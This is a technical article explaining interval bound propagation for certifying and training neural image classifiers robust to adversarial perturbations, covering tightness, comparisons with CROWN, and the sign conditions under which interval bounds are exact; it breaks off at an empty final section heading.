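# Why interval bound propagation works so well in certified training: bound tightness and the robustness-accuracy trade-off

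## Proving robustness and training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds on the outputs of a neural network when its input can vary within a known range. Researchers use it to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of an input. They also use it in certified training, which means training classifiers for which such proofs succeed. Of the common bounding methods, IBP requires the least computation and is the least precise, yet training on its bounds has tended to give better certified networks than training on more precise bounds.

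The demand for proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and attacked an image of an eight with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still read the worst image they had found as "eight". An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network read as "two".

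The allowed changes to an input x produce a box of possible inputs centred on x, called an ℓ∞ ball. Its size is set by the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single coordinate. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which is two or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Proving that it predicts the correct class t throughout the box means showing that the margin, the logit of t minus the logit of a rival class, is positive for every rival at every point. The box contains too many points to test one at a time, but a positive lower bound on each margin over the whole box proves the same thing.

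Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, proves that the network predicts the correct class over the whole region. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, because a weak one can miss proofs that exist. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

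### Interval bounds, layer by layer

IBP assigns every neuron an interval that contains all the values the neuron can take. At the input, the interval of each coordinate has its centre at the pixel's actual value and radius ε. Write c for the vector of centres and r for the vector of radii. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b (a convolution is a special case) turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

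where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is there because the extreme of a weighted sum occurs when each input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum the same way: the upper end for a positive weight, the lower end for a negative one. Next comes the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval, [max(0, c − r), max(0, c + r)]. Half the sum and half the difference of these ends are the centre and radius for the next linear layer. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

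At the last layer, the quantity to bound is the margin, which is the true class's logit minus a rival's. Gowal and colleagues fold this subtraction into the final weight matrix and bound the result directly. This avoids the precision lost when the upper end of the rival's interval is subtracted from the lower end of the true class's. Suppose one hidden unit h lies in [0, 1], the true logit is h + 0.5 and the rival logit is h. The logits' intervals are [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], so subtracting them gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives a margin of exactly 0.5. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) writes the lower bound on the margins as [W̃]₊ l + [W̃]₋ u + b̃, where W̃ and b̃ are the weights and bias of the logit differences, l and u are the lower and upper ends for the last hidden layer, and the subscripts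 + and − select the positive and negative weights.

The folding removes this kind of loss in the last layer only. Take a network with a single input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden units that happen to do the same thing, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), with the output margin

$$m = 0.5 + h_1 - h_2.$$

The hidden units are always equal, so the true margin is 0.5 for every x and the network is robust. IBP gives both h₁ and h₂ the interval [0, 1]. Within these intervals, the margin is smallest at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 and largest at h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so IBP returns [−0.5, 1.5] and cannot certify the network, even though no input produces either combination. A box has one interval per neuron and cannot represent that two neurons move together, and IBP computes the bounds for every later layer from that box. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*,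 illustrate the same failure with a two-layer network on two inputs, where the true margin is at least 0.3 everywhere in the region but the IBP lower bound is −0.6.

Interval bounds always contain the true values, though they may be wider than necessary. A positive lower bound therefore proves robustness, but a negative one doesn't show whether the network is robust.

### More precise methods

Linear relaxations keep some of the information that a box discards. They bound each neuron below and above by linear functions of the previous layer instead of by constants. Where the input of a ReLU cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and the relaxation is exact. Where the input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper function is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the lower function, CROWN, a widely used method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes either the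 constant 0 or the identity, depending on which of −l and u is larger. CROWN then substitutes these functions backwards through the layers until the margin is bounded by a linear function of the original input, and only then inserts the ends of the input interval. If x in the two-unit example ranges over [0.2, 1], CROWN replaces both hidden units by x, the two cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.5, whereas IBP gives [−0.3, 1.3]. Over the full range [−1, 1], CROWN does no better than IBP. It bounds h₁ from below by 0 and h₂ from above by (x + 1)/2, which again gives −0.5 at x = 1. A related method, DeepZ, gives its lower line the same slope as the upper one and gets a lower bound of 0, which is just too low to prove robustness. Calling one method "more precise" than another is therefore a claim about typical networks, and for most pairs of methods it has only experimental support.

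Given enough time, complete verifiers decide exactly whether a network is robust on a region. Most current ones use branch and bound. They start with an incomplete bound that is quick to compute, such as a linear relaxation. Where that bound is too weak, they split the problem, for instance by whether a ReLU's input is negative or positive, and bound each part again. In the two-unit example, one split at x = 0 is enough, because both hidden units are 0 on one side and equal to x on the other, and the margin is 0.5 on both. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and many instances can't be solved with reasonable computing resources. Researchers therefore set a time limit per input. Gowal and colleagues used an older kind of complete verifier,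 based on mixed-integer optimisation, with a limit of ten minutes. If it failed, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the input as vulnerable.

### Training on a lower or an upper estimate

A network that has seen only ordinary training is rarely robust, so no verifier can certify much about it. Robust training changes the objective. Rather than the loss at the training input x, it minimises the worst loss in the region around x:

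$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), t\big)\Big], \qquad L(y,t) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{\,y_i - y_t}\Big).$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, B_ε(x) the region, y the vector of logits and L the cross-entropy loss. Computing the inner maximum is as hard as exact verification, and training would require it for every example at every step, so an easier substitute is needed.

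Adversarial training uses the loss at a point that PGD has found. That point belongs to the region, so its loss can be at most the maximum, and it falls short whenever the attack misses the worst point. Classical certified training takes the opposite side. It computes an upper bound on every difference y_i − y_t and puts these bounds into L in place of the real differences. Since L grows with each difference, the result cannot be smaller than the true worst case. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state the relation as a chain:

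$$L_{\text{adversarial}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{certified}}.$$

In the two-unit example, the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.47 at every input, so this is also the worst-case loss that adversarial training would minimize. The IBP loss is ln(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.97. The excess doesn't correspond to any mistake the network could make, but IBP training still works to reduce it. Suppose the output weights on h₁ and h₂ are a and −a instead of 1 and −1. The true margin remains 0.5 for any a, while the IBP lower bound becomes 0.5 − a. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore shrinks a, and IBP can prove robustness once a drops below 0.5. Shrinking a does no harm here because the two units cancel anyway, but in a real network the weights under this pressure are usually useful for classification. Certified training therefore makes robustness easy to prove but tends to lower standard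 accuracy, whereas adversarial training keeps more standard accuracy and resists attacks well but produces networks that are hard to verify.

### How IBP became a training method

Interval arithmetic is much older than deep learning. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) brought it into training through abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. They described several ways to propagate a set through a network, including interval boxes, with different trade-offs between speed and precision. They also made the computation differentiable so that gradient descent could optimize the resulting bounds.

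Gowal and colleagues took the plainest of these options, the box, and worked out how to make training on it stable. (Later papers often cite the published version, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*.) Their loss is a weighted sum,

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

in which the first term is the ordinary loss at the unaltered input. The weight κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify, and falls gradually to a final value, for which they tried both 0 and 0.5. Over the same steps ε climbs from 0 to its target. On CIFAR-10 this took 50,000 of the 100,000 training steps, after a warm-up of 5,000. They also found that it can pay to aim higher than the radius of the eventual test: their best MNIST network (MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits) at ε = 0.1 had trained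 at 0.2.

The schedule for κ helps balance the two accuracies, but the schedule for ε is essential. In Gowal and colleagues' ablation on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without the ε schedule got above 11.35% accuracy. This is also the share of ones among the MNIST test digits, so these networks probably gave the same answer for every input. Gowal and colleagues attribute the problem to intermediate intervals that explode in large networks when the radius is large from the start. The other ingredients mattered less, and mostly for small networks. For the smallest of three networks, folding in the last layer alone cut the median certified error from 30.1% to 26.2%. Replacing Mirman and colleagues' softplus loss with cross-entropy alone cut it to 25.7%, and both changes together cut it to 24.9%. For the largest network, folding in the last layer made hardly any difference.

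With this recipe they reached a certified accuracy of 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, against 80.68% for the best earlier result they list. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they report 32.04%, up from 21.78%, though their table also lists an earlier method with 26.67% at a very slightly smaller radius. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP reached 50.02%. This was level with their own run of a method by Wong and colleagues that builds on a linear relaxation, but below the 53.89% that Wong and colleagues had published. IBP was also faster than the other robust training methods throughout. An epoch on the small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues.

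More surprisingly, a better verifier could add little after training. On Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% and the complete verifier certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04% at 8/255, but the gap was larger at 2/255, where they were 44.12% and 50.02%. IBP bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network, but they were almost sufficient on these because the weights had adapted to the bounding method.

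### The loosest bounds train the best networks

IBP's success cannot be due only to its low compute requirements, which let researchers train bigger networks and try more settings. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several bounding methods and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They also scored each method's precision on a fixed network from ordinary training, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, where a larger area means higher precision.

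| Bounding method used in training | Precision on a fixed network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the last. The hBox row is perhaps the oddest. hBox treats ReLUs that may change sign as IBP does and uses back-substitution for everything else. On any given network, it provably certifies every input that IBP certifies. A network that IBP trains to 86.8% certified accuracy would therefore score at least as well under hBox, yet training on hBox bounds ended three points lower.

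Kaulen and colleagues (August 2026) still find that the best results come from methods that rely on IBP, although most of these now combine its loss with an adversarial one. More precise bounds are almost by definition better for proving properties of a trained network, but the least precise bounds in common use have worked best for training, and the rules of interval arithmetic don't explain why.

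## What tightness measures

IBP training changes a network's weights until interval bounds work well on it, so explaining its success requires measuring how well these bounds fit a particular network. Mao and colleagues compare the box that IBP computes around the network's outputs with the smallest box that would still be correct. They define the network's tightness as the ratio of the two boxes' widths.

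### The optimal box and the layer-wise box

For a network f and a box of inputs, the optimal box is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains f(x′) for every x′ in the input box. Along each output coordinate, it runs from the smallest value the output takes to the largest. IBP computes the layer-wise box by drawing the smallest box around the first layer's outputs, feeding that whole box into the second layer, drawing the smallest box around the result, and so on to the last layer.

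Each step of this procedure is exact when its inputs fill a box. The rule r′ = |W|r gives the exact range of each output of a linear layer, and applying ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the exact range of the ReLU. But the box after the first layer usually contains points that no input produces, and the next box has to cover the images of those points too. The layer-wise box therefore always contains the optimal one and is often much larger.

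The optimal box loses nothing that a robustness proof needs, as long as it bounds the margins (the logit of class t minus each rival's logit) and not the logits themselves. Lemma 3.1 of Mao and colleagues shows that, for any continuous classifier, t has strictly the highest logit everywhere in the input region if and only if the optimal lower bound on every margin is positive. (They subtract in the other order, so in their notation the upper bounds have to be negative.) The input region is closed and bounded, so each margin reaches its minimum at some input in the region. If t has strictly the highest logit everywhere, it does so at that input too, and the minimum is positive. Conversely, if all the minima are positive, t has strictly the highest logit everywhere. Different margins may reach their minima at different inputs, in which case no input reaches the corner of the box where all margins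 are smallest at once. The result still holds, because robustness puts a separate condition on each margin.

The lemma would be false for a box around the logits. In the previous section's example with the logits h + 0.5 and h, even the optimal box contains the point (0.5, 1), where the rival wins, even though the first logit is always larger. The lemma also concerns the full input box of radius ε, which includes impossible pixel values near the ends of the brightness scale. A network can be robust on all the possible values but not on the full box.

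Finding the optimal box for a ReLU network's margins is at least as hard as exact verification, so Mao and colleagues start with a simpler kind of network.

### Radii in a deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation functions between them: f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁾···W⁽¹⁾x. It computes a linear function however many layers it has, so it would make a poor image classifier. But IBP still propagates bounds through it one layer at a time, its loss is still non-convex in the weights of all layers together, and there are formulas for both boxes.

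Take two layers, and let each input coordinate j move by some δⱼ of size at most εⱼ. Output i then moves by

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big)\,\delta_j .$$

This is largest when every δⱼ has its full size and the same sign as its coefficient in the large brackets, so the optimal radius is

$$r^*_i = \sum_j \Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big|\,\varepsilon_j .$$

IBP first gives hidden neuron k the radius Σⱼ |W⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ| εⱼ. It then multiplies each of these radii by the size of the weight that leads to output i and adds them up:

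$$r^\dagger_i = \sum_j \sum_k \big|W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\big|\,\varepsilon_j .$$

For more layers, one can multiply all matrices but the last into a single matrix and repeat the argument. This gives Theorem 3.2 of Mao and colleagues, in which ε is the vector of input radii:

$$r^* = \big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r^\dagger = \big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon .$$

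Both boxes have their centre at f(x). They differ only in whether the absolute values come after the multiplication or before it.

Each product W⁽²⁾ᵢₖW⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ is the effect of input j on output i along the path through hidden neuron k. In the real network, positive and negative effects between the same input and output partly cancel. IBP instead adds up the absolute values of the effects along all paths, and by the triangle inequality this sum is never smaller than the real effect. Similarly, *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that bounds on hidden neurons found by solving an optimisation problem can account for dependencies between variables, which interval arithmetic ignores. The paper still uses IBP bounds because they are popular.

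### Tightness as a ratio

Tightness is the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the layer-wise box,

$$\tau_i = \frac{r^*_i}{r^\dagger_i},$$

with one value for each output whose layer-wise radius is positive. It lies between 0 and 1. At 1, IBP is exact, and near 0 the interval bounds have almost nothing to do with what the network can output. In a deep linear network with the same radius ε for every input coordinate, ε cancels from the ratio and the input x never enters it, so τ depends on the weights alone.

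For a small example, let both layers have the weights

$$W^{(1)} = W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden neurons compute the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are s + d = 2x₁ and s − d = 2x₂. The product of the weight matrices is 2I, so the optimal radius is 2ε for both outputs. Taking absolute values makes every entry of both matrices 1 and every entry of their product 2, so the layer-wise radius is 4ε and the tightness is 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

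The factor of two comes from combinations of s and d that IBP allows but no input can produce. If the input box is centred at zero, s and d each range over [−2ε, 2ε], and IBP passes on the whole square of combinations. But s and d can't both be 2ε, because x₁ would then be 2ε, which is outside the input box. The reachable combinations fill only the diamond |s| + |d| ≤ 2ε, which has half the area of the square. The outputs would be most extreme at the corners that IBP adds to the diamond.

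In a linear network, τ also has a direct meaning for certification. Suppose that a margin equals m at the input x, and let a be the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients in the multiplied-out network. The true minimum over the region is m − aε, whereas IBP returns

$$m - \frac{a\,\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

The margin is positive for every radius below m/a, but IBP can prove this only for radii below τm/a. In the example, if the margin is the first output and the input is (0.3, 0), then m = 0.6 and a = 2. The classifier is robust up to a radius of 0.3, but IBP can certify it only up to 0.15.

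Mao and colleagues say tightness measures the gap between the robustness that IBP certifies and the network's true robustness. The formula confirms this for radii in the linear case. At one fixed radius, however, there may be no gap even when tightness is low, because the network's margin may be large enough to absorb the excess width.

### Local tightness in ReLU networks

With ReLUs, the ratio of the two boxes varies with the input and the radius, and computing the optimal box is intractable. Mao and colleagues get around this by looking at a vanishingly small region. If no hidden neuron at x has a pre-activation (the value that enters its ReLU) of exactly zero, then a small enough change to x switches no ReLU on or off. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and the network is linear near x. Let D⁽ᵏ⁾ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in layer k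 and a 0 for every inactive one. Local tightness is the ratio of the rates at which the two boxes grow as ε increases from zero:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\big|W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\big|\,\mathbf{1}}{\big|W^{(L)}\big|\, D^{(L-1)} \big|W^{(L-1)}\big| \cdots D^{(1)} \big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a vector of ones and the division is separate for each output. The numerator is the sum of the absolute gradients of an output with respect to all input coordinates, which ordinary backpropagation supplies. The denominator takes a single pass through the network with absolute weights and the same active neurons, so the whole measurement is cheap.

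If we put ReLUs between the two matrices of the example, the local tightness varies with the input. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the hidden pre-activations are s = 0.8 and d = 0.4. Both neurons are active, and the local tightness is 0.5, as before. At (0.2, 0.6), d is −0.4, so its neuron is inactive. Each output then depends on the input only through s, so no terms cancel and the local tightness is 1.

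The formula remains exact for a region of positive size as long as the IBP interval of every hidden neuron stays on one side of zero. At (0.6, 0.2), IBP gives d an interval of radius 2ε around 0.4, so the value 0.5 is right for every ε below 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the interval crosses zero and extends to −0.2. For each output, the optimal box is 1.2 wide and the layer-wise box is 2.2 wide. The true tightness is the ratio of these widths, about 0.545, so the local tightness of 0.5 underestimates it by 8%.

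On trained networks, the error appears to be smaller than that. Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with the exact value for a three-layer convolutional network. They computed the exact value with mixed-integer linear programming, which encodes whether each ReLU is on or off as a binary variable and finds the true extremes of the output. On MNIST, they trained the network with PGD or IBP at ε = 0.05. The mean relative error stayed below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, then rose slowly to 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where the training radius was 0.005, the error was below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network. For the IBP-trained network, local tightness was consistently too high by about 1.2%, and they don't explain why.

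An error of one or two per cent is too small to affect comparisons between training methods, whose tightness values can differ by orders of magnitude. But the check covers a narrower range than Mao and colleagues suggest. They cite the low CIFAR-10 error at a radius of 0.01 and describe this radius as larger than 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031, and 0.01 is only a little above 2/255. The exact computation also covered only a small network. In a deeper network, or at 8/255, more intervals may cross zero, which could make local tightness a less accurate estimate of tightness over the full region.

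### Box size, IBP loss and precision

Some papers in this literature use "tightness" for quantities that behave quite differently from τ. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for box size, the absolute width of the layer-wise box. For a linear network, the box size of a margin is 2aε/τ in the notation above. Box size grows when interval bounds become less accurate, but also when the network responds more strongly to its input.

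Halving every weight in the first matrix of the example halves the size of the box without changing its tightness. The layer-wise radius falls from 4ε to 2ε and the optimal radius falls from 2ε to ε, so τ is still 0.5.

Box size is nevertheless the right quantity for the problem that Shi and colleagues wanted to solve, which was that intervals explode at the start of training. They calculated the average factor by which the width grows from one layer to the next in an untrained network:

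$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})} = \frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big|W_i\big|.$$

Here Δᵢ is the width of a neuron's interval before the ReLU in layer i, and nᵢ is the number of inputs to each neuron in that layer. The factor of one half appears because the ReLU halves the interval's width on average. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so an interval and its mirror image are equally likely, and their parts above zero add up to one full width. With the widely used Xavier initialization, the growth factor is √nᵢ/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/nᵢ, which makes the factor exactly 1.

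This initialization prevents the explosion by making the weights smaller, which keeps the box size constant from layer to layer. Smaller weights also reduce the network's real responses in the same proportion, so τ does not change. Shi and colleagues note that the initialization can reduce the variance of the outputs, which may harm early training.

They ran into the same ambiguity with a warm-up penalty on layers whose average box became too wide relative to the input box. Without batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a stable mean and variance, training could satisfy the penalty trivially by making the network's outputs small. With batch normalization in every layer, the penalty was useful. In their ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the new initialization and a 160-epoch schedule, it lowered the share of test images that IBP failed to certify from 67.63% to 66.74%.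 Controlling box size can therefore help IBP training, but this improvement alone isn't evidence about τ.

The IBP loss also depends on the margin. It is a function of m − aε/τ, so it can fall because the margin grows, the network becomes less sensitive, τ rises, or the loss is evaluated at a smaller radius. In the two-unit network from the previous section, shrinking the two output weights lowered the IBP loss until IBP could certify the network. But the true margin never changed, so the optimal box has zero width and τ stays at 0 throughout.

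Mao and colleagues also compared tightness with the reciprocal of the IBP loss, so that higher was better for both, and found that the two diverged in practice. In untrained networks with the initialization of Shi and colleagues, adding layers made tightness fall exponentially, while the reciprocal loss rose slightly. Adding width also reduced tightness, though more slowly, and the reciprocal loss hardly changed. One would expect the loss to change little, because this initialization is designed to keep the box size constant.

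When networks are IBP-trained at different radii, comparing them by IBP loss gives results that depend on the radius chosen for evaluation. Networks trained at a very small ε had a very low IBP loss at that ε, which could be mistaken for robustness, but their loss was poor at a larger radius and their tightness was low. Comparing the networks by local tightness does not require choosing an evaluation radius.

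"Tight" and "loose" usually describe the precision of a bounding method. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses "tightness" for the upper bound on the worst-case loss, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* calls IBP "relatively loose". These uses compare IBP with other methods on a given network, whereas τ compares networks under IBP. CROWN would find the optimal radius of 2ε in the linear example, and the optimal radius for any other deep linear network however low its τ, because it multiplies the matrices together before it inserts the input interval.

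Methods differ in how they relate a ReLU's input to its output. A figure in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* illustrates this for an unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u. IBP allows every point in the rectangle with inputs from l to u and outputs from 0 to u. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU, is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and it covers less than half of the rectangle. Both regions give the same output interval, [0, u], so the triangle helps only if a later step uses the link between input and output, for instance to let two paths cancel.

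IBP can therefore be a loose method and still give tight interval bounds on networks trained with it. If τ equals 1 on every margin over the region, IBP returns the optimal box, so a complete verifier could not certify anything more.

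## When interval bounds are exact, and what this demands of the weights

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP is exact for every input box, meaning that the layer-wise box always equals the optimal one. They show that propagation invariance in a two-layer deep linear network depends only on the signs of the weights, and that it rules out most combinations of signs. They conclude that exact bounds impose strong regularization by tightly restricting the networks that training can produce, and use this to explain why certified training reduces accuracy. The conclusion depends on the relevant weights being nonzero, a condition that the conference version of their paper did not state clearly.

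### Paths must agree in sign

For a two-layer linear network, subtracting the optimal radius from the layer-wise radius gives

$$r^\dagger_i - r^*_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_k \big|W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\big| - \Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big|\Big)\,\varepsilon_j .$$

Each product is the effect of one path from input j to output i. By the triangle inequality, none of the large brackets can be negative. The two radii therefore agree for every choice of ε only if every bracket is zero, and a bracket is zero exactly when no two of its paths have opposite signs. This proves Lemma 3.3 of Mao and colleagues: a two-layer deep linear network is propagation invariant if and only if, for every input j and output i, the products W⁽²⁾ᵢₖW⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ over all k are either all nonnegative or all nonpositive. The brackets do not depend on the box's position or size, so if IBP is exact on one box with a positive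 radius in every coordinate, it is exact on every box.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), used for both layers, fails this test. For the first output, the paths from x₁ contribute 1 and 1, but those from x₂ contribute 1 and −1. For the second output, the paths from x₁ contribute 1 and −1, and those from x₂ contribute 1 and 1. Two of the four input-output pairs have paths with opposite signs, which is why the tightness of this network is only 0.5.

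The lemma only separates exact networks from inexact ones, but the same calculation shows how much conflict a given tightness allows. For one output, let Pⱼ be the total effect of the positive paths from input j and Nⱼ the total size of the negative ones. The true response to input j has size |Pⱼ − Nⱼ|, whereas IBP uses Pⱼ + Nⱼ, so the excess is twice the smaller total. If all inputs have the same radius, adding up over the inputs gives

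$$\frac{\sum_j \min(P_j, N_j)}{\sum_j (P_j + N_j)} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}.$$

The left side is the share of the total path effect that comes from paths whose sign opposes the majority for their input. For a ReLU network, the formula holds for local tightness and counts only paths through active neurons. In the example, the share is one path in four, or 25%, which matches τ = 0.5. It is 1% at τ = 0.98, the value Mao and colleagues measured on a small convolutional network after IBP training at large radii. A network's bounds can therefore be nearly exact even if many of its weights have the wrong sign, as long as the paths through those weights have little effect.

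### Every block of four signs must multiply to plus

The lemma is about individual paths. Theorem 3.4 of Mao and colleagues turns it into a condition on the product matrix M = W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾, which describes what the network computes. Choose two inputs j and j′ and two outputs i and i′. In the current version of the paper, the theorem assumes that the weights connecting these inputs and outputs to the hidden layer are nonzero for every hidden unit. If

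$$M_{ij}\,M_{ij'}\,M_{i'j}\,M_{i'j'} < 0,$$

then the network is not propagation invariant.

To prove this, suppose that the network is propagation invariant and choose any hidden unit k. The entry Mᵢⱼ is a sum of path effects that never have opposite signs. The path through k has a nonzero effect, so Mᵢⱼ is nonzero and has the sign of W⁽²⁾ᵢₖW⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ. The same holds for the other three entries. The product of all four entries therefore has the same sign as the product of the four path effects through k. Each of the four weights involved appears in two of these paths, so the product of the path effects is

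$$\big(W^{(2)}_{ik}\,W^{(2)}_{i'k}\,W^{(1)}_{kj}\,W^{(1)}_{kj'}\big)^2 > 0.$$

A negative product of the four entries would contradict this.

The theorem applies to any two rows and any two columns, so three signs in a block always determine the fourth. Take a square product matrix with d rows and d columns, and choose the signs in its first row and first column. The block formed by rows 1 and i and columns 1 and j then fixes the sign of Mᵢⱼ, and every remaining entry belongs to such a block. Mao and colleagues prove this as Corollary A.1 by filling in the matrix one neighbouring block at a time. If the first row is (+, −, +) and the first column has the signs +, +, −, for example, the matrix has to be

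$$\begin{pmatrix} + & - & + \\ + & - & + \\ - & + & - \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a copy of the first or its exact opposite.

The first row and the first column share one entry, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100. If all 100 signs were chosen by coin flips, the chance of an allowed pattern would be 2⁻⁸¹, or about one in 2.4 × 10²⁴. A matrix with m rows and n columns has m + n − 1 free signs, so a matrix that maps the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to ten outputs has 3,081 free signs out of 30,720.

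An allowed sign pattern in the product matrix does not guarantee exact bounds, because paths can still cancel inside a single entry. *T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, gives an example with two inputs that each range over [−0.01, 0.01]. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the output is 5h₁ − 3h₂. This simplifies to −4x₁ − 4x₂, which ranges over [−0.08, 0.08]. The sign condition holds because a single output gives no block of four signs that could violate it. But each input reaches the output through one path with effect 5 and another with effect −9. Interval arithmetic does not cancel these effects, so it returns [−0.28, 0.28].

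### Exact dense networks are non-negative after sign flips

Making all weights non-negative is a simple way to prevent conflicting paths, but the sign can also differ between layers. Lin and colleagues prove that interval analysis is exact for any number of linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign, since every path then has the same sign.

Lemma 3.3 implies a partial converse for two-layer networks without zero weights. Flipping a hidden unit means changing the sign of all weights into and out of it. The two changes cancel, so a linear network still computes the same function, and neither box changes. We can therefore flip hidden units until all weights into the first output are positive. The sign of a path from input j through hidden unit k to this output is then the sign of W⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ. By the lemma, this sign must be the same for every k, so each column of W⁽¹⁾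 has a single sign. Replacing xⱼ by −xⱼ wherever that sign is negative makes the whole first layer positive. The sign of a path through hidden unit k to output i is now the sign of W⁽²⁾ᵢₖ, so each row of W⁽²⁾ also has a single sign, and reversing the outputs whose rows are negative makes the second layer positive too.

A dense two-layer linear network is propagation invariant exactly when flipping the signs of some inputs, hidden units and outputs can make all its weights positive. Any two outputs therefore move in the same direction whichever input changes, or in opposite directions whichever input changes. For example, if raising one input increases both outputs, raising another cannot increase one and decrease the other.

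This is more restrictive for a classifier than it may first appear, because the outputs that matter for certification are the margins. Let both layers have the weights

$$W^{(1)} = W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All weights are positive, so IBP computes both logits exactly. But the margin between them has weights (1, −1) on the hidden units. The paths to the margin have effects 2 and −1 from x₁, and 1 and −2 from x₂. The margin's true radius is 2ε and its layer-wise radius is 6ε, so its tightness is one third. Non-negative weights make the output bounds exact, but subtracting one logit from another to form a margin introduces negative weights.

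Suppose we require exact bounds on the margins between all pairs of classes, again with no zero weights in the first layer or in the margins. The derivation above then applies with the margins as outputs. After flipping hidden units, one class of each pair has the larger weight at every hidden unit, so the classes form a single ranking. If "truck" ranks above "cat" and "cat" above "frog", any change to a pixel that favours truck over cat also favours cat over frog, though the sizes of the two effects can differ freely. It is hard to imagine a good classifier for photographs with this structure, so the result supports the claim of strong regularization for dense linear networks.

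### Zero weights can remove the restriction

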